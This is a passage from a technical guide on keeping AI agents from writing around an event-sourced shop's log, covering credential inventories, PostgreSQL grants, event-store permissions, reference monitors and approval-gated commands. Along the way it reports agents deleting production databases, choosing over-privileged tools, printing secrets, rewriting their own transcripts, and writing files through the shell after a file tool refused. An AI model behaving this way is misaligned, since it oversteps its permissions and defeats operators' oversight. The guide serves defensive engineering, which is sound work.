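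The other difference is who triggers the writes. Abdelwahab notes that many people now reach Railway through an agent and have much less engineering experience than its earlier users. The shop's complaints staff would never have written SQL against the balance table, but an agent working for them can do so on each complaint, perhaps without their knowledge. A team can remember the few emergency edits that one administrator makes in a year, but not those of an agent that handles fifty complaints a day, even if it bypasses the handler only occasionally.

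No published figures compare how often administrators and agents make unrecorded changes, so it is unclear whether agents make more of them per task or are only more numerous. Either way, if an organization blocks its agents but lets staff keep the same login, its log will still have gaps.

### Event-sourced systems in the public record

None of the published accounts of these incidents describes an event-sourced system. As far as the accounts show, PocketOS, Lemkin's project and the Supabase project kept their current data in ordinary tables, and the Maryland experiment used an ordinary relational schema. No well-documented public case of an agent writing around an event store is known.

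The lack of published cases is weak evidence that agents do not make small direct writes. The known incidents destroyed whole databases, and the owners noticed quickly. A row that changes from 380 to 430 stops nobody's work, and as the previous section showed, the shop may notice it only months later, if at all. Companies also have little reason to publish a wrong balance they have corrected.

Causes such as a forgotten token or a wrong address are the same for an event store as for any other database, but the consequences differ. If the deleted volume had contained only projections, the shop could have rebuilt them from the log. A shop that keeps its projections and its event store in one database, under one administrator's login, would lose both.

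Restoring an event store from an old backup can cause new events to reuse positions that a projector has already handled, a problem that an ordinary database does not have. Suppose an agent deletes the volume with the shop's event store just after A-17 reached position 2, and the latest backup ends at position 1. The balance table survives on another volume and shows 380 as of position 2. After the restore, replaying the log gives a balance of 500. The customer now buys something for 30. The handler therefore accepts the purchase and appends "credit spent 30" at position 2, because that position is free again. The projector skips the event, since it has already handled position 2. The log now gives 470 and the table shows 380, but the customer has spent 150 of the original 500 and should have 350.

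## Finding and closing the agent's write paths

Whatever its reasons, an agent can write around the log only with a credential that permits the write. An engineer protecting the log therefore starts by listing the agent's write paths, meaning every route by which it could change something. Most are passwords, tokens and tools, but a file the agent can edit is also a write path if another program later runs it with higher privileges.

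Telling the agent to use the safer path does not replace finding and closing its other write paths. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test with 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose a tool with excess rights in more than 30% of cases, although a weaker tool would have been enough. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) proposes training models to treat a stronger tool as a last resort. This may lower the rate, but the agent can still use the stronger tool.

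### The inventory

The inventory has four steps.

1. List every credential that the agent holds or could read.
2. Find out what each credential can really change.
3. Name the event that would record each change.
4. Decide for each path whether to make it a command, make it read-only, remove it, or allow it with a separate record.

The list in step 1 includes more than the agent's own settings. It also covers passwords in scripts and settings files, saved logins of command-line programs, and the build and release system's secrets. The engineer should search from the operating-system account that runs the agent, because that account determines what the agent can read. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-0 by Default*, ran three coding agents in containers and found that a process could read the environment variables of any other process of the same user. These are settings that a program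 receives when it starts, and they often contain passwords. When asked to read such a secret, Codex CLI's agent printed it in all five runs and Claude Code's in four of five, while Gemini CLI's agent read it but masked it before printing. If the shop runs its agent and its command service under one account, the agent can obtain the command service's password.

Tools belong on the list too, since a tool may use a credential that is never exposed to the agent. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) includes a test tool described as changing an employee's manager by a direct SQL update, "bypassing API validations and workflow triggers". Real tool descriptions are seldom this explicit, so the engineer has to check what each tool executes.

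In step 2, a credential's name is a poor guide to what it permits, as PocketOS learned from a token it had created for web domains. Similarly, an agent that holds a classic GitHub token with the "repo" scope gets roughly 40 tools. Sixteen of them can make changes, and they work on any repository that is open to the user. In the PostgreSQL database, the command `\dp` lists who may do what to each table. A login has the rights granted to it directly, to every group it belongs to, and to everyone.

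The engineer also has to check whether a credential can be used to obtain further rights. In their 1975 tutorial *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder ask whether there is any way a user called O'Hara could access file X. Answering this requires checking whether O'Hara has permission, whether O'Hara can change that permission, and whether O'Hara can change who may change it. A cloud token that cannot write to the database but can read the stored database password fails this check.

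Step 3 separates the direct writes from the unmodelled operations, for which nobody can name an event.

In step 4, the engineer decides what to do with each path based on what the agent's work requires. If the agent needs to make the change and the shop will want to explain it later, the path becomes a command. If the agent only needs to read data, the path becomes read-only, and if no task needs the path, the engineer removes it. Some necessary changes don't belong in the shop's history, such as restarting a program that has stopped responding. The paths for these changes can stay open if another system records them.

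Suppose the complaints agent has three credentials: a database login, a token for the shop's whole cloud account, and a key for the payment company's billing API. The login was used to create both the balance table and the events table, because this shop keeps its event store in the same PostgreSQL database as its balances.

| Credential | What it can change | Event that would record it | Decision |
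|---|---|---|---|
| Read-model owner login | Rows in the balance table | "Credit granted" or "credit spent" | Replace with a read-only login; send commands for changes |
| Read-model owner login | Rows in the events table | Any type, and a forged event looks real | Remove; only the command service appends |
| Read-model owner login | Table structure, through schema migrations | None | Remove; the release system runs migrations and keeps their history |
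| Read-model owner login | Feature flags and limits in a settings table | None yet; "goodwill limit changed" would fit | Make it a command that a manager must approve |
| Cloud account token | Storage volumes and backups | None | Remove |
| Cloud account token | Anything behind the passwords it can read | Depends on the password | Remove |
| Cloud account token | Running programs, by restarting them | None needed | Allow with a narrower token; the cloud company's activity log is the record |
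| Billing API key | Refunds to bank cards | None yet; "refund issued" would fit | Make it a command; the agent gives up this key |
| Billing API key | Nothing, when it only looks up payments | None needed | Replace with a read-only key |

All three credentials have to change because each one covers write paths that need different decisions. If the cloud company cannot limit a token to restarts, the shop can put the token in a small service that accepts only restart requests.

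A feature flag is a setting that turns a function on or off without a new release. Teams easily overlook flags because they contain no customer data. Suppose the agent switches off the goodwill limit of 25, sends a valid command to grant A-17 a credit of 50, and switches the limit back on. The log then contains a normal event from the correct handler, but nothing to show why the handler accepted a credit above the limit. Changes to a flag therefore need to be recorded as events if the flag affects what handlers accept, but not if it only sets the website's colours.

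A separate record is useful only if the agent cannot edit it. Li and colleagues found that Claude Code and Codex CLI could rewrite their own session transcripts when they ran without permission checks. The shop should therefore rely on a log that the cloud company keeps.

### Token scope and lifetime

Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's database, lets users limit a project token's scope (what it can act on) to a single environment, such as staging. Abdelwahab also describes a connection for AI tools that leaves no token on disk. The user logs in through a browser and selects the projects the tool may reach, and the resulting tokens are short-lived. Abdelwahab concludes that an agent cannot "go rogue" this way because the set of tools is fixed. That holds only if the agent has no other route to Railway, such as an old account token in a file.

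Limiting a token's scope and limiting its lifetime protect against different accidents. A one-hour token that an agent finds in a file a month later no longer works. But an agent with a fresh token can delete a volume well within the hour, so a short lifetime does not make up for a wide scope.

Some products keep the credential away from the agent. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026), a threat analysis that includes a test of one such product, Corvic Security Vault, reports that the agent's code only named a connector and the vault completed the authenticated call. The testers used their own account and made only read requests to outside services. Such a vault would stop an agent from copying the billing key, but the agent could still make refunds if the connector allows them.

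Rights can also be narrower than a token's scope. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes the tools an agent sees, the need for a tool at the current step, the arguments, the data returned, and the authority a sub-agent receives. For A-17, a limit on arguments could cap a refund at 120, the amount the customer spent. Sub-agents, which an agent starts to do part of its work, need their own limits. In 45 runs by Li and colleagues, a sub-agent could write outside its working folder exactly when its parent could.

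*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* also recommends measuring false denials, where a control refuses a legitimate request. In an event store, these are more than an inconvenience, because refusals are one reason agents look for a way around the store.

### Separate identities in the database

The rule for the database is that only the projector may write projections, only the command service may append events, and nobody may update or delete events. Each program needs its own login for this, which PostgreSQL calls a role. An administrator sets up the roles once:

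```
CREATE ROLE log_owner NOLOGIN;
CREATE ROLE readmodel_owner NOLOGIN;
CREATE ROLE command_service LOGIN;
CREATE ROLE projector LOGIN;
CREATE ROLE agent LOGIN;

ALTER TABLE events OWNER TO log_owner;
ALTER TABLE balances OWNER TO readmodel_owner;
REVOKE ALL ON events, balances FROM PUBLIC;

GRANT SELECT, INSERT ON events TO command_service;
GRANT SELECT ON events TO projector;
GRANT SELECT, INSERT, UPDATE, DELETE ON balances TO projector;
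GRANT SELECT ON balances TO agent;
```

If the agent now tries to set A-17 to 430, PostgreSQL returns "permission denied for table balances", and the row still contains 380. The administrator must also revoke any older grants that `\dp` shows for other logins. If the events table takes its positions from a sequence (a counter in the database), the command service also needs USAGE on that sequence to get the next number. It should not have UPDATE, which would also let it reset the counter.

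Revoking all of a role's rights and granting back what it needs is safer than revoking individual rights. Panaversity's *Append-Only Events*, a tutorial for agent builders, revokes UPDATE and DELETE on an events table and adds a trigger that rejects both. But a role that had been granted all rights would still have TRUNCATE, PostgreSQL's separate right to empty a whole table, and the tutorial's trigger does not run on TRUNCATE. Saltzer and Schroeder explain that a mistake in a list of prohibitions tends to let someone through unnoticed, whereas one in a list of permissions tends to block someone, who then complains.

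Similarly, revoking a role's right to update the balance column has no effect if the role has permission to update the whole table, according to PostgreSQL's *GRANT* manual page.

These grants do not bind the owner of a table. An owner can give up the right to update it, for example, but can always take it back:

```
GRANT UPDATE ON events TO CURRENT_USER;
UPDATE events SET amount = 70 WHERE position = 2;
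```

An owner can also drop the table or change its definition, and no command can revoke that right. Members of the owning role can do the same if their membership lets them use its rights. The owner of the schema, the named group that contains the tables, can drop them too. Superusers, PostgreSQL's administrators, bypass all these permission checks. Both owner roles above therefore have no login, and the agent's old login must lose its ownership, its memberships and any superuser status.

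Functions are another way around the grants. Crunchy Data's *Privileges*, a copy of a chapter of the PostgreSQL manual, notes that every role may call a new function by default. PostgreSQL can run a function with its owner's rights instead of its caller's. If someone wrote a function called fix_balance this way, the agent could still change A-17 through it. The chapter advises revoking the default right in the same transaction that creates the function, so there is no moment when others can call it.

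### What event stores offer

Dedicated event stores have their own access controls, but their default settings leave much open.

| Store | Right to append events | Default to change | Who gets past the controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| PostgreSQL table | INSERT on the table | Every role may call new functions | Owners and superusers |
| KurrentDB | Write on the stream | Every logged-in user may write to and delete ordinary streams | Members of the group $admins |
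| Axon Server | The role PUBLISH_EVENTS | Access control is off | Users with the role ADMIN, who manage all other users |

KurrentDB, Kurrent's event store, groups events into streams, such as one per account. Its newest release in Kurrent's *Release notes* (2026) is 26.1.3, from 2 October. Kurrent's *User authorization* lists five rights on a stream: to read, write or delete it, and to read or write its metadata. None of them allows editing an event, but the shop has to block deletion, which it can do by changing the default access list so that only the command service may write and nobody may delete. Kurrent also recommends withholding the right to write metadata, because the access list is part of the metadata. Members of $admins keep full access whatever the list contains, so an agent's login should never be in that group.

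*Stream authorisation policies* (Zimarev, 2024) described how changing access rules could mean updating the access list on every stream, and a store can have millions of them. Kurrent has since added policies that apply to all streams whose names start with the same text, such as "account". These policies need a paid licence, and KurrentDB ignores the old access lists once they are on. A team that switches without copying its restrictions into the new policies would therefore reopen its streams, because the default policy lets ordinary users write and delete.

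Axon Server, which stores events and also delivers commands to their handlers, fits the rule most directly. AxonIQ's *Access Control for Axon Server* lists separate roles for sending commands (DISPATCH_COMMANDS) and appending events (PUBLISH_EVENTS). The shop would give its agent only the first of these and a role for queries. It should not grant the agent USE_CONTEXT, which permits every operation in one part of the store, or the older WRITE, which combines events and commands. It should also withhold SUBSCRIBE_COMMAND_HANDLER, which lets a program register itself as a handler.

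Kafka, a message system that some teams use as their event log, also has access lists. The engineer should check these lists and the setting that names "super users", which Apache Kafka's *Authorization and ACLs* describes.

Connectors, which move data between systems, also create write paths and belong in the inventory. Kurrent's *What's New* describes one that accepts web requests and appends them as events, and another that runs SQL statements on PostgreSQL or SQL Server for each event. An agent that can send requests to the web connector could append "credit granted 50" without a database login, unless the shop checks the requests. Anyone who can edit the SQL connector could make it write to the balance table.

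### The command service as a reference monitor

Closing the other paths leaves the command service as the only way into the log, so the service has to be trustworthy. The usual test for such a component comes from a study for the US Air Force. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, considered computers that people with different security clearances shared, and assumed that one of them might be hostile. The study proposed a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what is allowed. The mechanism that does this must meet three requirements:

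- The system must always invoke it.
- Nobody may be able to tamper with it.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

Saltzer and Schroeder turned similar ideas into design principles. "Complete mediation" means checking every access to every object, including during recovery and maintenance. "Economy of mechanism" means keeping the design small and simple, because normal use does not reveal unwanted access paths and someone has to find them by inspection. They also describe a "protected subsystem", a set of programs and data in which only those programs can access the data and outsiders can call the programs only at fixed entry points. In an event-sourced system, the events are the data and the commands are the entry points.

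The database grants meet the first requirement for the events table, as long as nobody else has the command service's password. Anderson added that any program that works without the check becomes part of the security apparatus and must itself meet the other two. In the shop, this applies to the projector, the migration program, the connectors, and anyone with emergency access. The projector can write any number to the balance table, so its code needs the same protection as the handlers.

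An agent can tamper with the service without editing its code. If it can change the goodwill limit, the feature flags or the release process, it can make the handler accept whatever the agent submits. The agent must therefore not be able to change these either.

A business application is unlikely to meet the third requirement in full. Anderson faulted an operating system of 200,000 to 300,000 instructions for failing it, and a command service built on modern frameworks may be larger. The shop can still separate the code that checks commands and appends events from the code that sends emails or draws web pages. The first part is then small enough to review closely, though a review won't prove it correct.

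Li and colleagues applied Anderson's requirements to the safeguards of current agents. Rules in the prompt met none of them, because the model may ignore the rules and other text in its input can override them. Checks outside the model did better, but only on the path they covered. In one experiment, Gemini CLI's file tool blocked writes outside the working folder, but the model wrote the file through the command line in all five runs, four times after the file tool had refused. The experiment used one model and few runs, but it shows why the shop should not rely on a filter in the agent's SQL tool. With the owner's password in a file, the agent could use the command line to run a statement the filter had blocked, and only the database could refuse it there.

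A reference monitor checks whether the agent is allowed to take an action, not whether the action is a good idea. An agent allowed to grant up to 25 of credit can still grant 25 to the wrong customer. The log will then contain a mistake, but the shop can see it and correct it.

### Routes that borrow stronger rights

Even an agent with no write permission can cause writes through programs and people that have it.

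Migrations are the most obvious write path. A coding agent might write a migration that adds a currency column to the balance table and, to resolve a complaint, also sets A-17 to 430. The release system runs the file with the owner's rights, so the grants do not stop it. *A Hybrid Dependency-Aware Framework for Task Decomposition and Dynamic Agent Generation* (2026), on moving databases from Oracle to PostgreSQL, argues that an agent that drafts SQL does not need access to production. The agent's drafts can run in an isolated PostgreSQL container, and a policy check or a person should approve changes to logins and privileged functions. The shop can add a check that rejects any migration that inserts, updates or deletes rows in the events or balance tables. It should also run migrations for projections as readmodel_owner, which cannot touch the log. If a new column needs values, the projector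 can fill it during a rebuild.

Application code is harder to control. Suppose the agent edits the projector so that it adds 50 whenever the account is A-17. The projector then writes 430 with its own login. A rebuild does not remove the error, because the new code adds the 50 each time, and comparing the table with a recomputed copy shows no difference if both use the changed code. The control is to have a person who did not ask for the change review every code change in the command service, the projector and the release system. The agent's account on the code host must not be able to approve or merge these changes.

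The separation fails when programs share a service account, because the database assigns rights by login. If the agent and the projector use the same login, the administrator cannot take a right away from the agent without breaking the projector. Each program therefore needs its own login, and the agent should not run under the same operating-system account as any other program. After splitting a shared account, the administrator has to change the old password, because copies of it may still be in scripts.

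The shop needs emergency access because the command service itself can fail, so it keeps one superuser login in a vault that the agent cannot read. Two employees release the login together, which applies Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of separation of privilege. The login expires after a few hours, and a system outside the database records the session and raises an alarm. The agent may suggest the repair, but a person runs it. Afterwards the shop changes the password and adds the missing events to the log.

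### Attempting the forbidden writes

A missing restriction causes no errors, so nobody notices it until somebody tries the forbidden action. The shop should try the forbidden actions itself, with every credential in the inventory, each time it deploys new software, because a deployment can add tables, functions or grants that reopen a path.

Kurrent's tutorial on stream policies contains a suitable pattern. Kurrent's *Stream Policy Authorization* lists test users, the streams they try to reach, and whether each attempt should succeed. For the shop, the list could begin like this:

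| Credential | Attempt | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's database login | Read the balance of A-17 | 380 |
| Agent's database login | Update the balance table | Permission denied |
| Agent's database login | Append to the events table | Permission denied |
| Agent's database login | Switch to either owner role | Permission denied |
| Projector's login | Append to the events table | Permission denied |
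| Command service's login | Update or delete an event | Permission denied |
| Agent's cloud token | Delete an empty volume created for the test | Refused |
| Agent's billing key | Refund a small payment the shop made to itself | Refused |

The read in the first row must succeed, because a wrong password would also make every write fail, and the test would pass without checking permissions. For the same reason, the test must look specifically for a permission error. The list should also include legitimate commands, to catch false denials.

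The attempts should be harmless if the database allows them. This one changes no rows:

```
BEGIN;
UPDATE balances SET balance = balance WHERE false;
ROLLBACK;
```

PostgreSQL checks permissions before it looks for rows, so an UPDATE that matches no rows still returns an error if the role lacks the UPDATE right. If the role has the right, PostgreSQL returns `UPDATE 0`, which means the test has failed even though the table is unchanged. Testing TRUNCATE this way is too dangerous because it could empty the events table, but the function `has_table_privilege` can report whether a role has the TRUNCATE right without running the command.

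The permission test covers only listed credentials, so the search for passwords and tokens has to run again before the test. Anderson made the same point about teams that tested computers by trying to break into them. If a team failed, the state of the system's security was unknown. The permission test gives stronger evidence for the paths on its list, because each attempt has a definite expected answer, but it doesn't cover a token in a file that the search missed.

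If a forbidden write succeeds, the release system should stop the deployment, and the engineer should add the path to the inventory. The path may have been open since before the previous deployment, so the engineer also has to find out whether the agent has already used it.

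## Giving the agent commands that cover its work

With its write paths closed, the shop's complaints agent can read that A-17 has a balance of 380 but cannot change anything. The customer still has a written promise of 50 for the late parcel. The agent needs a command that can pay the 50 under the shop's rules, and other commands for the rest of its work. Without them, complaints pile up until somebody restores the agent's database login.

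### A command for credit corrections

Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the standard's July revision, gives each tool a unique name and a schema for its input. For credit corrections, the definition could look like this:

```
{
  "name": "grant_credit_correction",
  "description": "Add credit that the shop owes a customer and has
    not paid. For returned goods, use record_return.",
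  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "additionalProperties": false,
    "required": ["account", "amount", "reason", "evidence"],
    "properties": {
      "account":  { "type": "string", "pattern": "^A-[0-9]+$" },
      "amount":   { "type": "integer", "minimum": 1, "maximum": 500 },
      "reason":   { "enum": ["late_parcel", "wrong_price", "other_promise"] },
      "evidence": { "type": "string" }
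    }
  }
}
```

The maximum of 500 is well above the goodwill limit of 25 because a manager may approve more than 25. The goodwill limit belongs in the command handler, which can return the reason for a refusal and a suggested next step.

The model fills in these four fields. The program that runs the tool adds three more before it sends the command to the handler.

| Field | Value | Where the program gets it |
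|---|---|---|
| Actor | agent/complaints | The login that made the call |
| Expected version | 2 | The position it noted when it last read A-17 for the agent |
| Idempotency key | complaint-812/credit-correction | The complaint number and the name of the command |

The schema forbids extra fields, so the model can't supply its own actor. This prevents the problem in Ujhoodha's example, where an event named a user who did not appear in the request. An idempotency key identifies an intention, so a repeated request takes effect only once. If the model made up a new key for each attempt, a retry could pay the customer twice.

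The handler then checks the command in this order:

1. The fields match the schema.
2. This login may send the command, and complaint 812 concerns A-17.
3. No event on the account has the same idempotency key. If one does, the handler returns the earlier result and stops.
4. The account's last event is still at position 2.
5. The evidence is a message that the shop sent to this customer, and no earlier credit cites it.
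6. The account's goodwill credit over the past 30 days, including this amount, is at most 25.

If all six checks pass, the handler appends the event with the store's usual position check. Matching the complaint to the account prevents a mistyped number from crediting the wrong customer. The handler accepts only the shop's own messages as evidence because customers can write anything in theirs. It adds up 30 days of goodwill credit because an agent could otherwise pay 50 as two grants of 25. An agent that handles fifty complaints a day could still give away 1,250 daily, so the shop may also want a daily limit for the agent.

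The handler has to look for a repeated key before it checks the version. Suppose a correction of 20 succeeds at position 3 but the reply gets lost, and the program resends the command, still with expected version 2. If the handler checked the version first, it would reject the retry because of the event the command had already added.

Kurrent's *Appending events* describes a similar protection in KurrentDB. If a program repeats an append with the same event IDs and the same expected version, the store reports success and adds nothing. But the store does not otherwise require event IDs to be unique, so the handler still has to look for the key. KurrentDB numbers a stream's events from zero, so A-17 would be at version 1 after two events.

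### From refusal to approval

The command for 50 fails the limit check. The handler appends nothing and returns a message such as this:

```
{
  "refused": "over_goodwill_limit",
  "detail": "Limit 25 per account in 30 days. Requested: 50.",
  "current": { "position": 2, "balance": 380 },
  "next": "Call request_approval with key
    complaint-812/credit-correction. Tell the customer
    that a manager will decide."
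}
```

The Model Context Protocol (2025) distinguishes malformed requests from errors that arise while a tool runs, such as a breach of a business rule. Errors of the second kind go back to the model in the tool's result, with feedback it can use to correct itself. Prisma's old error message also suggested a next step, but that step was a flag the agent could set on its own, whereas the next step here sends the agent to a person.

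Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, measured how much the wording matters. They blocked actions that a change in the data had made unsafe, and counted how often four small open models retried them.

| What the model learned after the block | Tried again |
|---|---|
| The version had changed, plus a possibly outdated copy of the data | 48.2% |
| The version had changed, plus the current data | 26.6% |
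| A condition had failed, plus the current data | 5.2% |
| Which condition had failed, and the value found | 1.6% |

Most of the improvement came from including the current data and saying that a condition had failed. The last step, from 5.2% to 1.6%, was smaller than the five-point difference the researchers had set in advance as meaningful. Larger models may need less help, but the fuller message adds almost no burden for the shop. The guard blocked the unsafe writes in all four cases, so the wording affected only the number of useless retries.

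The request for approval needs a stored copy of the command. Pan and Hou (2026), in *Agent-First Tool APIs*, describe business software with 85 tools for agents. When a request exceeds a risk threshold, the software suspends it, saves its parameters and resumes only after a person approves. The manager at the shop therefore approves exactly 50 for A-17, whatever the agent sends later. The handler then repeats its checks, using the position that the manager saw, and appends the event:

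```
{
  "position": 3,
  "type": "credit correction granted",
  "account": "A-17",
  "amount": 50,
  "reason": "late_parcel",
  "evidence": "email-2291",
  "actor": "agent/complaints",
  "approved_by": "manager/ruiz",
  "idempotency_key": "complaint-812/credit-correction"
}
```

The log now gives 430. The shop has to teach its handlers and projectors the new event type before it releases the tool.

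The agent may also read the balance table before the projector has processed position 3, find 380, and conclude that the command failed. To prevent this, the handler should return the new position, and the agent's read tool should wait until the table has reached it. Axoniq's *Domain-Aware AI Agents Need a System of Record* calls this guarantee "read your writes".

### Why the command carries a version

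The store's position check covers only the short time between when the handler reads the events and when it appends a new one. Before that, an agent may take half a minute to read emails and decide. Suppose an employee grants the promised 50 during that half-minute, as an ordinary "credit granted 50" at position 3. When the agent's command arrives, the handler reads all three events and could append another 50 at position 4 without a conflict in the store, leaving the customer with 480 instead of 430. If the command carries an expected version of 2, the handler refuses it because the account is now at version 3.

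Zheng and colleagues tested such guards on sixteen operations, such as restarting a job or granting a role, in a PostgreSQL database. In the main test, another program changed the data just before the write. Some changes made the planned action unsafe and others were harmless.

| Guard | Unsafe writes, share of all 3,520 attempts | Blocked writes, share of 1,600 harmless changes |
|---|---|---|
| None, a direct write | 45.5% | 0% |
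| A check followed by a separate write | 45.5% | 0% |
| Version recorded by the program | 0% | 80% |
| Safety conditions inside the write statement | 0% | 0% |
| Strictly isolated transaction with retries | 0% | 0% |

Five of the eleven test conditions contained a harmful change, and the unguarded write went wrong in all five. That gives the 45.5%, which is therefore not an estimate of how often agents cause damage. In a second test, the changes came at random times. With sixteen busy writers, up to 66.0% of direct writes were unsafe, but the separate check let through at most 0.2%. The check ran just before the write, so few changes fell into the gap between them. Most of the danger comes from the time the agent spends thinking, and the expected version covers that time.

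The study also supports having the program, rather than the model, record the version. When the guard used the version the model typed into its proposal, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe writes. In 43.7% of its proposals, Phi-4-mini typed a different version from the one it had been shown. If the data then advances to the version the model typed, the guard allows the write. Other models copied the number almost perfectly, and current commercial models probably do too, but the program can record it without relying on a model.

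A strict version check can block valid actions, as the 80% shows. If the customer buys something for 30 while the agent is deciding, the shop still owes the 50, but the check blocks the payment. Checking only the conditions that matter avoids this, but it can miss hazards that the written conditions don't cover. Zheng and colleagues tested five such hazards, and the condition guard let all five through in every trial. The version guard stopped three and missed the two in which the change happened in another table.

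For A-17, the handler can combine the two approaches, since it can read which events arrived after position 2. If they are all purchases, it proceeds. If any are not, including event types added later, it refuses and returns the new events to the agent. This check misses changes outside the account's events, such as a manager lowering the goodwill limit, so the handler also has to read the limit when it decides.

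### How much one command should cover

Instead of designing a command for each operation, the shop could offer a single "set field" command that takes an account, a field and a new value. The agent would set the balance of A-17 to 430, and the handler would append "balance set to 430". A rebuild would preserve the change because it has an event. But the handler would have no rule to apply, because the command doesn't distinguish a goodwill credit from a mistake. Reports on customer spending or goodwill couldn't use the event either.

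Dudycz calls events of this kind "property sourcing" and considers them an anti-pattern, since an event like "last name changed" does not describe the operation behind it. On A-17, such an event could also make the balance wrong. If the customer buys something for 30 after the agent has read a balance of 380, the balance falls to 350 and should be 400 after the correction, but "balance set to 430" would leave out the purchase.

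Very narrow commands cause the opposite problem. If the shop has one command for parcels that are a week late and another for parcels that are two weeks late, a parcel that never arrives fits neither. The agent can choose the nearest command and record a false reason, or leave the task undone. Its operator may then go back to SQL.

A workable rule is to have one command for each set of checks. A late parcel, a wrong price and a broken promise all need evidence and fall under the same limit, so they can share a command with a "reason" field. A return needs other checks, such as whether the goods have arrived and what the customer paid for them, so it should have its own command.

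*MCP-GRANITE Benchmark* (Paschalides, Symeonides and colleagues, 2026) tested how the number of tools affects agents. It offered the same functions at four levels of detail to nine models that run on local hardware. The models attempted 81 tasks in simulated settings such as a smart home, for a total of 8,748 trials. Four tools, grouped by kind of task, gave the best results, improving task completion by 16.4% over eight to ten single-purpose tools and by 33.6% over one tool for everything. With the single tool, the models answered without calling it in 28.2% of runs.

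The study used small models with at most ten tools and did not test whether the resulting records were correct, so it is weak guidance for a team with sixty commands and a commercial model. Still, it suggests that separate commands work better than a single "change account" tool with an "action" field. The number of tools need not match the number of event types, since one tool can lead to different events depending on its arguments.

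To find missing commands, the shop can go through last month's complaints and its staff's manual database edits and check whether a command covers each one.

| Task | Command | Event |
|---|---|---|
| The shop never paid a promised credit | Grant credit correction | Credit correction granted |
| Goods worth 120 come back, and the customer wants credit | Record return | Goods returned |
| Goods worth 120 come back, and the customer wants the money on a bank card | Issue refund | Refund requested, then refund issued |
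| The customer asks why a purchase of 400 failed | None needed | None |
| The customer wants to merge two accounts | None yet | None yet |

### When no command fits

The list of commands will never be complete, so the agent needs something to do when a task has no command. Under the grading rules of *AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether agents know when not to act, the agent should acknowledge the gap and state that it cannot finish the task with its tools. A workaround with other tools counts as a failure even if it completes the task.

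An agent may also have overlooked a suitable command. *Δτ-Bench* (2026) includes a tool called explore_capabilities for agents whose current tools are insufficient. It passes the agent's question to a manager program, which searches the full tool catalogue and returns a short report and any tools that fit. The manager never runs a tool, so the search cannot change data. The shop could copy this design, as long as the search offers only commands that the agent's login may use. Otherwise the agent could gain new rights by asking for them.

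If the search finds nothing, the agent should be able to call a second tool, "request operation". It takes the complaint number, the result the customer needs, and what is missing. It leaves the accounts unchanged, puts the request in a queue for the staff, and returns a message the agent can pass on, for example that a person will merge the two accounts by tomorrow.

The staff then need a way to do the work without SQL. One option is an employee-only "manual adjustment" command that requires a written explanation. It resembles "set field", but it adds or subtracts an amount, so it can't cancel a purchase, and a second employee has to approve it. Engineers can also use the queue to decide what to build. If staff merge accounts three times a week, that operation should have its own command.

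### Raw appends and SQL as alternatives

Commands take work to design, and two proposals would let agents write more freely. In *Event stream and source everything*, Smits suggests letting agents append to event streams but not update or delete anything. Mistakes stay visible, and a person or another agent corrects them with a further event. In Smits's example, an agent files an invoice under "marketing" and a person later moves it to "legal".

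This works well for invoice categories because little happens between the mistake and the correction, but a customer can spend a wrong credit before it is corrected. Suppose the agent wrongly appends "credit granted 50" to A-17, which raises the balance from 380 to 430. The customer buys something for 400 and has 30 left. The correction of −50 then brings the balance to −20, and the shop has to ask the customer for money. Smits recommends peer review for anything that touches money, but the reviewer would be doing by hand what a command handler does in code. Smits also suggests replacing old events with a snapshot once everything looks correct, but the shop could then no longer recompute the balance from the full history.

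Kurrent's server for AI assistants offers this kind of access. Its tool for writing events takes only a stream, an event type, data and metadata, according to Glama's *KurrentDB MCP Server*, a directory entry with the server's instructions.

Besides appending events, the agent can use this server to change what people see through projections. Kurrent documents that the agent can create projections and update their code. Another tool tests a projection by writing sample events. In Ujhoodha's example, the two sample orders for one customer come to 201.49, and the projection's status afterwards shows the same total next to those of other customers. The data is made up, but the test orders appear to have ended up in the ordinary totals. An engineer should therefore connect this server only to a test copy of the store.

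The second proposal lets agents write SQL and moves the rules into the database. Kalumin and Deshpande propose a "constraint governor", a component that tracks all the rules and decides how the database enforces each one. PostgreSQL's own CHECK constraints apply to one row at a time, so they cannot add up the events of A-17. The researchers built an extension for rules that span several tables, and it ran up to 2.41 times as fast as the best correct alternative they tested. But the prototype relies on writers calling its functions and does not stop an SQL statement that omits them. The researchers acknowledge that a mandatory program between the writers and the database, such as a command service, could enforce the rules instead.

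In an event-sourced system, the larger problem is that a valid row is not an event. A constraint could keep the balance of A-17 from falling below zero, but a direct change to 430 would satisfy it and still leave the log at 380. Constraints are more useful on the events table, as a second check behind the handler:

```
ALTER TABLE events
  ADD CONSTRAINT one_event_per_key
    UNIQUE (account, idempotency_key),
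  ADD CONSTRAINT correction_is_explained
    CHECK (type <> 'credit correction granted'
           OR (reason IS NOT NULL AND actor IS NOT NULL));
```

If a bug makes the handler skip its check for a repeated key, the database still rejects the second payment. Events from before the change have no key, and PostgreSQL allows any number of rows without one. Kalumin and Deshpande's idea of having a new rule raise alerts before it blocks anything would also suit a new limit in the command handler.

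| | Raw append | Validated command | SQL with constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the change have an event? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Who checks it first? | Nobody | The command handler | The database, for declared rules |
| Agent tries to give A-17 a credit of 50 | The store accepts it | The handler sends it to a manager | The database accepts it unless the limit is a constraint |
| Task that nobody planned for | The agent invents an event type | The agent requests an operation | The agent writes a new statement |

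Microsoft's SQL MCP Server can give agents either plain table access or a set of commands. According to *Introducing SQL MCP Server* (2026), it accepts no free-form SQL and builds each statement from the agent's parameters, which prevents malformed queries. But an agent whose role may update a table can still call the tool "update_record" with the account A-17 and a balance of 430, which is the same direct write as before. All seven built-in tools are on by default, including those that create, update and delete rows. The announcement's short setup example lets anonymous callers perform every action on a customer table.

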